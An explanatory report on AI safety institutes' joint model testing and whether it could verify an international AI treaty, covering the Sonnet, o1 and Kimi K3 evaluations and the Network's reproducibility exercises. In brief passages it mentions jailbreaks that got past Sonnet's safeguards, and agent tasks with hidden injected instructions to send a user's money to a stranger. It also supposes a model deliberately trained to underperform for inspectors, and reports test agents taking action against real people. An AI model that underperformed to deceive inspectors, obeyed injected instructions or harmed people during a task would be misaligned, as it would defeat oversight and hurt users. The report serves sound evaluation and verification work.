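# Joint testing by AI safety institutes as a model for verifying international AI agreements

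## What AI safety institutes are and what verifying an agreement requires

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and a year later nine countries and the European Union formed a network of such bodies. In late 2024 the UK and US institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and the network also runs joint exercises. Experts disagree over whether this cooperation could grow into a way of checking that states comply with an AI treaty. The disagreement is partly about what powers the institutes have and partly about what inspectors would have to do under a treaty.

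### Origins and legal basis

The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) began at the first international summit on AI safety, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. On the last day, 2 November 2023, the government turned its four-month-old Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent institute that would test new models before and after release. Companies would then no longer be "marking their own homework", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. At the summit, 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration on AI safety. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* says a smaller group of 11 countries agreed with the leading AI companies to collaborate on safety evaluations.

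The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the American counterpart in the same week. Its *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023) placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, to carry out duties that an executive order from President Biden had just given the department. The UK institute is also part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024).

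Neither body started with power over AI companies. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the British institute, states that the institute "is not a regulator", will not declare any system safe and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The case for creating it was that companies ran most evaluations of advanced models themselves, and no outsider, including governments, could verify the results. The paper also lists, among projects the institute might take up, methods to "verify compliance with the UK's or other countries' regulatory frameworks for AI". This is close to treaty verification, though it concerns national rules.

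On 1 April 2024 the UK and US governments agreed a memorandum on how their institutes would work together. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods and infrastructure, and to perform at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also intended to explore staff exchanges and to share information as far as national laws and contracts allowed. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds shared access to models, which the government's summary does not mention. Shared access matters because companies decide who can see their unreleased models, whereas anyone can test a public one.

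In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving the US institute a framework for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British partner and suggest ways for the companies to make their models safer. The memorandums are not legally binding, as *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) points out, so the first joint tests of unreleased models depended on the companies' goodwill.

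American testing is still voluntary, including under the framework the White House completed in August 2026 for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced US models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). CBS News reported the following month that the White House had not released the framework's text (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

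### The Network

The plan for a wider group dates from the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The steps "may include" exchanging or jointly creating evaluations, and sharing information about the capabilities and risks of models "as appropriate".

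The signatories and founding members differ slightly. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not join at the launch. Kenya, which had not signed, became the last founding member after an American announcement in September, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington policy institute. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. NIST's *FACT SHEET* names the ten members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. China is not a member, an absence that TIME called notable in its report of the meeting.

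The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) contains only modest commitments. It describes the network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world" and sets priorities in research, testing, guidance and inclusion (helping countries with less expertise). On testing, the members plan to "work towards building common best practices for testing advanced AI systems", which "may include conducting joint testing exercises". They also plan shared approaches to interpreting test results, "where appropriate". The statement does not oblige members to give each other access to models, accept each other's results or act on them. Some members had no institute at the time, and the statement refers to "government mandated offices" alongside institutes.

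### New names

The UK institute, the US institute and the Network have all since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The UK change came first, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explained that the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and that this focus would not include bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change".

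In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, complained that officials had for too long used "censorship and regulations" "under the guise of national security", and renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It was also told to assess "adversary AI systems" and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This last task gives CAISI its own stake in how closely foreign inspectors may examine American models.

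By October 2026, the US institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The name fits President Trump's switch to the term "super intelligence". The State Department extended the term that month to its emails, speeches and official titles, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*. A White House office recently asked the institute's officials to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The institute has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026).

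In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the Network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. The ten members stayed the same, and the UK became Network Coordinator.

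### What an evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The UK institute's founding paper uses "evaluation" more broadly, to
include testing the strength of a model's safeguards and tendencies such as deceiving its operators. Capability matters most for a treaty that limits what models may be able to do.

The same model can pass or fail a test depending on the tools and number of steps the tester allows. In a common hacking exercise, the tester sets up a practice server with a known weakness and hides a short secret code on it. The model passes if it reports the right code. If the tester only types the problem into a chat window, the model can describe how someone might break in, but it fails because it cannot access the server. If the tester adds a command line and a program that feeds the result of each command back to the model, with a limit of 30 steps, the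 model might find the weakness but run out of steps before it can use it. With a limit of 300 steps, the same model might find the code.

An agent design is the set of prompts, tools and step limits that let a model act on a task over many steps. Elicitation is the wider work of prompting and equipping a model so that a test shows its full ability. Good agent design, clearer instructions and repeated attempts are all large parts of elicitation.

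The effect also appears in real tests. In mid-2026 UK AISI reported that evaluators usually cap how much computing power an agent may use, and that raising the cap changes its measured capability and even how fast the best models appear to be improving. A pass is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. A model that finds the code without cheating has the ability, but a failure shows only that this model did not find it with this equipment. The institute's founding paper called the danger that evaluators will underestimate what a system can do the "evaluation-capability gap".

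### What makes verification different

Verification means gathering evidence to judge whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. It can use the same tests as other work on AI models, but for a different purpose.

The purpose of scientific measurement, a term now reflected in the Network's name, is to find out how capable a model is. The answer can be a range with caveats, and later work can correct it without accusing anyone. The scientist can also usually assume that the model under study is the one it is claimed to be. An inspector has to judge whether a party is complying when that party may have good reason to mislead. A wrong judgment could leave a violation undetected or break up an agreement that both sides were keeping.

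When a company tests its own model for safety, it picks the tests and decides which results would delay a release. That may work well for the company, but a foreign government has to rely on the company's own account of the results.

Under licensing, a government regulator with legal authority over a developer grants or refuses permission, and courts and penalties enforce its decisions. Rival states have no common regulator, so a state that catches another breaking a treaty can protest, retaliate or withdraw. The UK institute does not license models, since it takes no part in decisions to release them.

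CSIS compares the institutes to the US agency that crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars. Most manufacturers volunteer because a good rating sells cars. The comparison fits a company that wants customers to trust its model, but it fits a treaty less well because a state that has secretly exceeded the limit gains nothing from an accurate test.

### Five requirements

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will have a model able to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and that they will use evaluations to check this. Five conditions would have to hold, and if any one failed, each state could be left unsure whether the other was complying.

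1. Coverage. Each state declares every model that falls under the rule, and the model that the inspector tests is the real one. A state could otherwise declare its weaker models and run a stronger one in a data centre nobody knows about, or hand over a version that it had trained to do badly.

2. Elicitation. The test shows what the model can do with the prompts, tools and running time that a determined user would give it. If the model fails to break in within 300 steps, the inspector needs grounds for believing that it would also fail with 3,000.

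3. Repeatability. Different inspectors who test the same model get the same answer, or answers close enough to support the same finding. If one state's experts see a break-in and the other's do not, each government can stand by its own people.

4. A limit. The parties agree on the level at which a score becomes a violation. "Able to break into a well-defended network" has to turn into a particular practice network, a number of attempts and a rate of success, or three break-ins in ten tries will mean whatever each side wants it to mean. A treaty could instead limit the compute that goes into training a model. Inspectors would then have to account for chips and their use, and evaluations could at most support that work.

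5. Acceptance. Parties that distrust one another accept the inspector and grant the access that the inspector needs. The reluctance can come from both directions. A state may fear that inspectors will learn its companies' secrets or the military uses of a model. The inspectors may not want to reveal their tests, since evaluations that bear on national security draw on what the UK institute's founding paper calls "very sensitive knowledge".

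## How the US and UK institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The US and UK institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Newer models have since overtaken both. The tests are still relevant to verification because the institutes published their methods and scores in detail, so readers can check how far the two governments' findings about the same model agreed.

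### Procedure

The institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (US AISI was the US institute's name at the time). Each chose its own tasks and reported its own scores, although they helped each other with methods and interpretation. Their tests of Sonnet's safeguards were the most similar. Both took harmful requests from the same public collection, but the UK institute counted how often the model complied, while the US institute rated how helpful its answers were from 1 to 5.

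US AISI and UK AISI describe the procedure in their technical report on Sonnet. They had access to the model for a limited period before its release. Staff first ran trials on a development set, a group of practice tasks that did not count towards the results, and read the records for faults that might be limiting the model's performance. They then adjusted the prompts and the test environment and ran the full set of tests. The institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the release and published them four weeks after it.

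In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent that ran commands on an isolated virtual computer. It had ten attempts at each of the US hacking tasks, and each attempt ended when it submitted the secret code or had used 100 messages.

Faults in the testers' equipment affected the scores. After the full run on Sonnet, the UK institute found that one tool kept timing out and that the agent was mishandling the name of the computer it was supposed to attack. Fixing these errors improved the results.

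The o1 test needed more adjustments because the version the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) changed the prompts, added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors and reran the full set of tests. They still thought that a version better adapted to tools might score higher. In one group of UK tasks, which required models to use software tools that might be faulty, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and its predecessor, o1-preview, in 73%. Such a large drop in a newer model probably reflects its trouble using tools more than any lack of ability.

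Both technical reports carry a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes also warned that their tests could not provide "a reliable comparison of capabilities" between models. They spent far less on each task than it would have cost to hire a person, so a user with a bigger budget might get better results from the same model.

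### Results

The table gives each model's score on three of the tests, followed by the score of the best comparison model. The hacking scores are Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The UK institute graded its hacking tasks by difficulty, and "apprentice" means the level of someone with one to three years of professional experience. In the machine-learning tasks, the model had to make another AI model better or faster. A score of 0% means no improvement, and 100% means the model matched the best human result.

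| Model and date of report | US hacking suite (40 tasks) | UK apprentice-level hacking tasks | US machine-learning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | 32.5% against 35% | 36% against 29% | 57% against 48% |
| o1, December 2024 | 45% against 35% | 36% against 46% | 48% against 49% |

The institutes reported two of these figures inconsistently. The 48% for Sonnet's best rival in machine learning comes from the technical report's summary, but the detailed results give 46.2%. The o1 report's summary gives o1's score on the UK tasks as 46%, the same as its rival's, but the results section and the official announcement, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, both give 36%.

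On the UK institute's easier hacking tasks, which it thought a technically minded beginner could solve, Sonnet scored 90% and o1 79%.

The published biology results come only from the US institute, because the UK institute withheld its own for both models. On multiple-choice questions about laboratory research, both models scored below human experts in most categories. With access to biology software, Sonnet beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. When the US institute made some of these questions open-ended for the o1 test, most models did worse, which suggests that the answer choices had helped them. Governments have strong reasons to want a second opinion on biology, but outsiders cannot tell whether the UK results agreed with the US ones.

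The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet, and both bypassed them, including with publicly known methods. The version of o1 they tested lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release.

### Different rankings on the two hacking tests

The two institutes' hacking tests ranked each model differently against comparison models. On the US suite, Sonnet solved 13 tasks, one fewer than both o1-preview and the earlier version of Sonnet released in June. On the UK apprentice-level tasks, it solved five, one more than the June version. OpenAI's o1 beat every comparison model on the US suite but came behind Sonnet on the UK tasks. If a treaty had banned any new model better at hacking than the best existing one, the US result would have suggested that o1 broke the rule, and the UK result that it complied.

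Sonnet's change of rank comes from a difference of one task, so it could easily be chance. The gap on the US suite, where o1 solved 18 tasks and Sonnet solved 14, seems less likely to be chance, because o1 solved every task that Sonnet solved and four more.

o1 solved all four of the tasks that only one model solved, which is decent evidence, but not proof, that it was better at tasks like these. If the models were equally good, each of the four tasks would be as likely to go to Sonnet as to o1. The chance of o1 getting all four would be ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%, and the chance of either model getting all four would be twice that, about 12%. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they treat a difference as established.

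Even this calculation may be too favorable to o1, because it treats the four tasks as independent. Three of them were cryptography puzzles that no other model solved, and a single skill could account for all three. o1 solved one of the puzzles in every attempt, another in three of ten attempts, and the third only once. If that one attempt had failed, o1's total would have been 17 tasks.

The gap was even smaller in the UK institute's tests. Sonnet's 46% is six of 13 tasks. The 36% for o1 does not match a whole number of tasks (four would be 31% and five would be 38%), but it implies that o1 was only one or two tasks behind. The UK institute judged o1 to be within the margin of error of the best comparison models at finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

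Both rankings may have been right. Fifteen of the 40 US tasks were cryptography puzzles, while the UK institute also tested skills such as attacking networks and navigating an operating system. A model that was unusually good at cryptography and average at everything else would do better on the US test. But there were too few tasks to tell whether this or chance explains the different rankings.

### Sonnet's scores in the two reports

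Sonnet was also one of the comparison models in the o1 report, so the institutes published two sets of scores for it within a month. Its score on the US hacking suite rose from 32.5% to 35.0%, and on the UK apprentice-level tasks from 36% to 46%. Its machine-learning score fell from 57.3% to 48.6%. Both the tests and the version of Sonnet had changed between the reports. The first report covered a pre-release version, and the second covered the version Anthropic had made public. The institutes had warned that a different version might perform differently.

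The newer version of Sonnet's score on the US hacking suite rose by just one task between the two tests, from 13 to 14. The US institute allowed ten attempts and 100 messages both times. The June version, which had been public throughout, fell from 14 tasks to 13, so the two versions swapped scores.

On the UK tasks, Sonnet's score rose from five out of 14 (36%) to six out of 13 (46%). Removing one task that the model had failed would by itself have raised the score to 38%, and solving one more task accounts for the rest of the increase.

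The machine-learning test changed the most. The US institute raised the number of attempts from five to ten and the message limit from 60 to 100. It also limited the time that an agent's tools could run to two hours, whereas an attempt could previously last up to ten hours. Both reports describe nine tasks, but the detailed results in the second omit one, predicting house prices, and that report's averages match the other eight.

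Most of these changes cannot explain why Sonnet's score fell. The score is an average over all attempts, so extra attempts make it steadier without lowering it, and a higher message limit should, if anything, help the model. Leaving out the house-price task would have raised Sonnet's original score slightly, to 57.8%. The time limit is a more likely cause, because training a model is slow and an attempt that ended without a submission scored zero. The institutes did not explain the drop.

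Scores also fell for two models that were already public before the first test. On the eight tasks that appear in both reports, the June version dropped from 44.1% to 30.0% and OpenAI's GPT-4o from 31.0% to 23.6%. The institutes identify the same releases of these models in both reports. All three models that appear in both reports scored lower the second time, which suggests that the test itself caused the fall and that the difference between the pre-release and public versions is not needed to explain it.

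The institutes' margins of error show how much a score might differ if the testers had picked other tasks of the same kind. As the institutes noted in the o1 report, they do not show how much it might differ with another agent design. An inspector who saw the June version's score fall by 14 points could conclude that the model was weaker than the one declared, even though it was the same model.

### Joint testing after 2024

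UK AISI's list of its publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, runs to late October 2026 and includes no joint report on an unreleased model after the one on o1. The two institutes may have run more joint tests without publishing the results.

Both institutes have continued to test models separately. The UK institute examined a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and in spring 2026 it published evaluations of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The US institute had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the US institute had just reached testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and that its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were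 still in effect in updated form.

In September 2026 the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give the UK institute their new models until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico story summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

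The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The UK institute could not have challenged the request because it has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). If an ally can lose access to US models at the White House's request, a rival state could hardly rely on the same arrangement.

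At the time, the UK institute had paused its highest-risk hacking tests because AI agents with internet access had taken action against real people during an evaluation. By 1 October it had tightened its controls and was able to resume most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A treaty inspectorate testing for hacking abilities would run the same risk, possibly on another state's territory.

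### The joint test of Kimi K3

The two institutes published another joint assessment in July 2026, this time of a model from a country outside the Network. The Beijing company Moonshot AI developed the model, Kimi K3. The US institute had already tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on its own. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the design and results of the joint test.

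The assessment included ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent weaknesses in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code the attacker likes on the target, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 weaknesses.

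The other part was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institutes gave Kimi K3 initial access to the network and ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt, while the two most reliable models in earlier tests had done so in six and seven attempts out of ten.

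The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help once it had access. Their simulated network was easier to attack than a real one in some respects, because nobody was defending it and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

This test was closer to a treaty inspection than the 2024 tests were, because two governments examined a model from a rival state and issued a single finding. But the institutes did not publish separate scores, so outsiders cannot check whether each would have reached the same finding independently.

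An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. An institute that downloads them can run the model on its own computers and repeat a test as often as it likes. The developer cannot watch the test or substitute a weaker model halfway through. The institute also does not need the developer's consent, which removes one of the main obstacles to inspecting a rival's technology.

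The institutes did not yet have this advantage when they assessed Kimi K3. They published their results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and before it released the weights. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted, and did not say whether Moonshot had agreed to the assessment. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so other testers can now check the results without asking the company.

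Open weights do not show whether a developer has a stronger, unreleased model, and they do not help with testing closed models, which include the leading American ones. To measure the full capabilities of the closed models, the institutes tested them with some safeguards switched off, which is not possible with the public versions.

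## Whether institutes in different countries get the same results

The US and UK institutes mostly chose different tasks when they tested Sonnet and o1, so those tests are weak evidence on whether institutes get the same results. The Network has published three joint exercises in which members worked on the same models with the same tests, but separate teams ran the same test in parallel in only parts of those exercises.

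### Two gaps in the pilot

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They wanted to study the process of joint testing, so they used public question sets that were already too easy to distinguish between the best models (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

One set, GSM8K, consists of grade-school mathematics problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples. The model scored 96.4% in the US institute's test and 94.8% in the UK institute's, but 89.9% in Singapore's.

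The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to two settings. A program marks this kind of test by finding the final answer in the model's reply and comparing it with the answer key. If the program picks out the wrong text, or a length limit cuts the reply off, a problem that the model can solve is marked wrong. After the teams debugged the code, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, so most of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the test. The UK score stayed slightly lower, perhaps because the UK team used different worked examples.

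The second gap, on SQuAD 2.0, did not close. In this test, the model reads a passage and is asked questions about it, including some the passage does not answer. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 in the UK institute's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the US institute's. The teams had deliberately used different prompts to see how much difference it made. The UK team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and the Singapore team gave it basic instructions and four examples. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time writing detailed instructions to suit the test.

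Prompts matter here partly because the test gives credit for matching words. Suppose the correct answer is "10 October 1911" and the model replies "October 1911". Both words in the reply are correct (a precision of 1), but they are only two of the three words in the correct answer (a recall of ⅔). The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 1 × ⅔ ÷ (1 + ⅔), or 0.8. Clearer instructions about the form of the answer could therefore raise the score even if the model understands the passage no better.

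The logs showed that the mathematics gap came from an error, and Singapore corrected its score. The logs cannot resolve the reading gap, because each score is accurate for the prompt that team used. If a treaty had set a limit of 80 on this test, the US team would have reported a violation and the other two would have reported compliance, even though no team had made a mistake.

A protocol would have to specify in advance how to handle differences in prompting. It could require every team to use the same prompt, which makes the test easy to repeat but may understate what the model can do. Or it could count the highest score any team gets, which better suits an agreement that limits capability. But a team could then tune its prompts so closely to the test questions that the score overstates the model's general ability.

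### Grading answers in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in full. The institutes tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model graded the answers as acceptable or not, and people fluent in each language then checked the grades.

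Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but the results for every language were within about 10% to 15% of the English result. Both models were worst at resisting jailbreaks and best at protecting intellectual property.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones, to see whether running the models on a different system changed the results. This part of the exercise came closest to checking repeatability, but neither the report's executive summary nor the shorter account from February 2025 gives the scores.

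The institutes published more about disagreements over grading. The automated grades looked fairly consistent across languages until human reviewers found errors, especially in Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The reviewers were not fully consistent either. Some answers opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions, and reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Safety questions have no answer key, unlike mathematics problems, so two institutes could disagree over whether the same reply about money laundering was safe.

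The UK institute also ran hacking tests for the group. It tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and on 13,000 prompts from France, with ten attempts at each. This time the members agreed on the prompts at the start and used the same software, the UK institute's Inspect, so they had much less work to do reconciling results than in the pilot.

However, shared software makes faults harder to notice. The pilot teams noticed the fault in Singapore's set-up because the other two teams had got different scores with their own. If all three had used Singapore's original settings, they would probably have agreed on an incorrect score of about 90%.

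### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, not including the United States. The US institute had helped lead the pilot and contributed to the analysis in the second exercise.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) fully describes the work Singapore led on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were plainly criminal, and a model passed by refusing. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%.

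Two other AI models graded the results. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient. When an agent began a criminal task and then paused to ask a question, people marked it as a failure because it had partly complied, while some AI graders passed it because it had not finished. People also disagreed with one another, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity.

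The institutes reported different figures even when counting the same results. Singapore ran the English tests for everyone, but the larger model's pass rate in English is 57.1% in Canada's chapter of the report and 60% in France's. The human graders could mark a task as impossible to assess, and excluding eight such tasks from the total would be enough to raise 57% to 60%.

The UK institute led the hacking tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that it ran them with Australia and the EU's AI Office. All three first ran two open-weight models with common settings to check that their systems were consistent. Each then changed particular settings to see the effect.

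The choice of test affected the results most. With the standard prompt, the stronger model solved 67.5% of tasks on InterCode, an easier set of 79 hacking problems, but only 10.5% on Cybench. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random worsened one model's performance, but the report names a different model in its detailed results than in its closing summary.

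This suggests that inspectors could tolerate some small differences in agent design. But the two models were weak at hacking, and a model that cannot solve a task gains little from more time. Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit might hold back more capable models. In its later work on the best models, described earlier, the UK institute found that larger budgets change scores.

Chance also affected individual results. The stronger model had a mix of successes and failures over ten attempts on 39 of the 79 InterCode tasks, and the weaker model did on 45. An inspector who allowed only one attempt per task could therefore get a different list of solved tasks by repeating the test. The average score became steadier over the first five attempts, but five more helped little.

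Faulty tasks caused some of the failures. The instructions for one InterCode problem named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search of the InterCode records found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Every institute that used the same tasks would encounter the same faults, so matching scores would not rule them out.

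### The same scenarios on separately built systems

Singapore and South Korea later tested repeatability more closely, outside the three exercises. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office scenarios that the two institutes designed together. In one, an assistant arranges a meeting with another company, using notes that mention a possible lawsuit against that company. It has to send everyone a summary without revealing the lawsuit to the other side.

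Both institutes tested the same three models ten times on each scenario, with the same AI grader and criteria, but each built its own test system. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and safely.

| Scenarios and model | Singapore's system | South Korea's system |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's scenarios, Model A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's scenarios, Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
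| Singapore's scenarios, Model C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's scenarios, Model A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea's scenarios, Model B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea's scenarios, Model C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce on independently built systems. The table is more encouraging, since the two results differ by at most five points in five of the six pairs. If the 17 runs that Singapore left out because they hit a limit are counted as failures, the results for all three pairs on South Korea's scenarios are within two points of each other.

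Model B's results on Singapore's scenarios are the exception. The model was fully safe in nearly every run on both systems, so the difference was in correctness. It met 91.3% of the correctness criteria on Singapore's system and 85.6% on South Korea's, a gap of about six points. The gap in the share of fully correct runs was 23 points, because a run had to meet every criterion to count. A treaty limit based on whether a model completes every step of a long attack could magnify small differences between laboratories in the same way.

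Grading caused much less trouble than in the third exercise. When people checked a tenth of the runs, they agreed with the AI grader on 99.3% of criteria for Singapore and 95.6% for South Korea. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, which measured agreement on whole tasks. But the institutes had also replaced broad judgments with narrow factual questions that leave less room for disagreement, such as whether any email disclosed an API key (a password that lets one program use another).

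### Who ran the tests

Not every member necessarily tests the models in a joint exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the role of each of the ten members in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Australia ran tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests in the third. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises.

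In the second exercise, Kenya's institute checked and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. In the third, it also wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them, adding risks familiar in Kenya to the test. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own framework. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best able to notice the mistakes in Kiswahili had little control over the grading system.

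Adan and colleagues accept that the records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles or lacked the means to do more. The effect on a treaty would be similar either way. A government that can write test questions but cannot run them has to trust another government's account of the results.

The Network's members can reply that they were trying to improve methods, not judge the models. The February 2025 summary says the results do not indicate whether any system is unsafe or fit for release. For that purpose, it made sense for Singapore to run the tests while native speakers checked the answers, and the gap on the reading test came from an experiment with prompts. This is a fair reason not to count the differences as failed inspections, but it also means the exercises cannot show that the institutes would agree in a real inspection, where a government might have reasons to dispute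 the result.

### What the Network has agreed

In February 2026 the Network published a list of principles in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Under these principles, evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. They should also decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. The members had not settled which measures to prioritise when money is short, how to test whole AI systems as opposed to models, or how much information to share.

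More detailed guidance followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it is meant to make evaluations by different organisations easier to compare. Much of the advice in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* would help prevent errors like the one in the pilot. Evaluators should start with small trial runs, read the records of failed attempts and keep full logs with the exact settings. They should record which company hosted the model, because the same model can perform differently on different services. They should also apply the same scoring rules to every model and check AI graders against human judgments.

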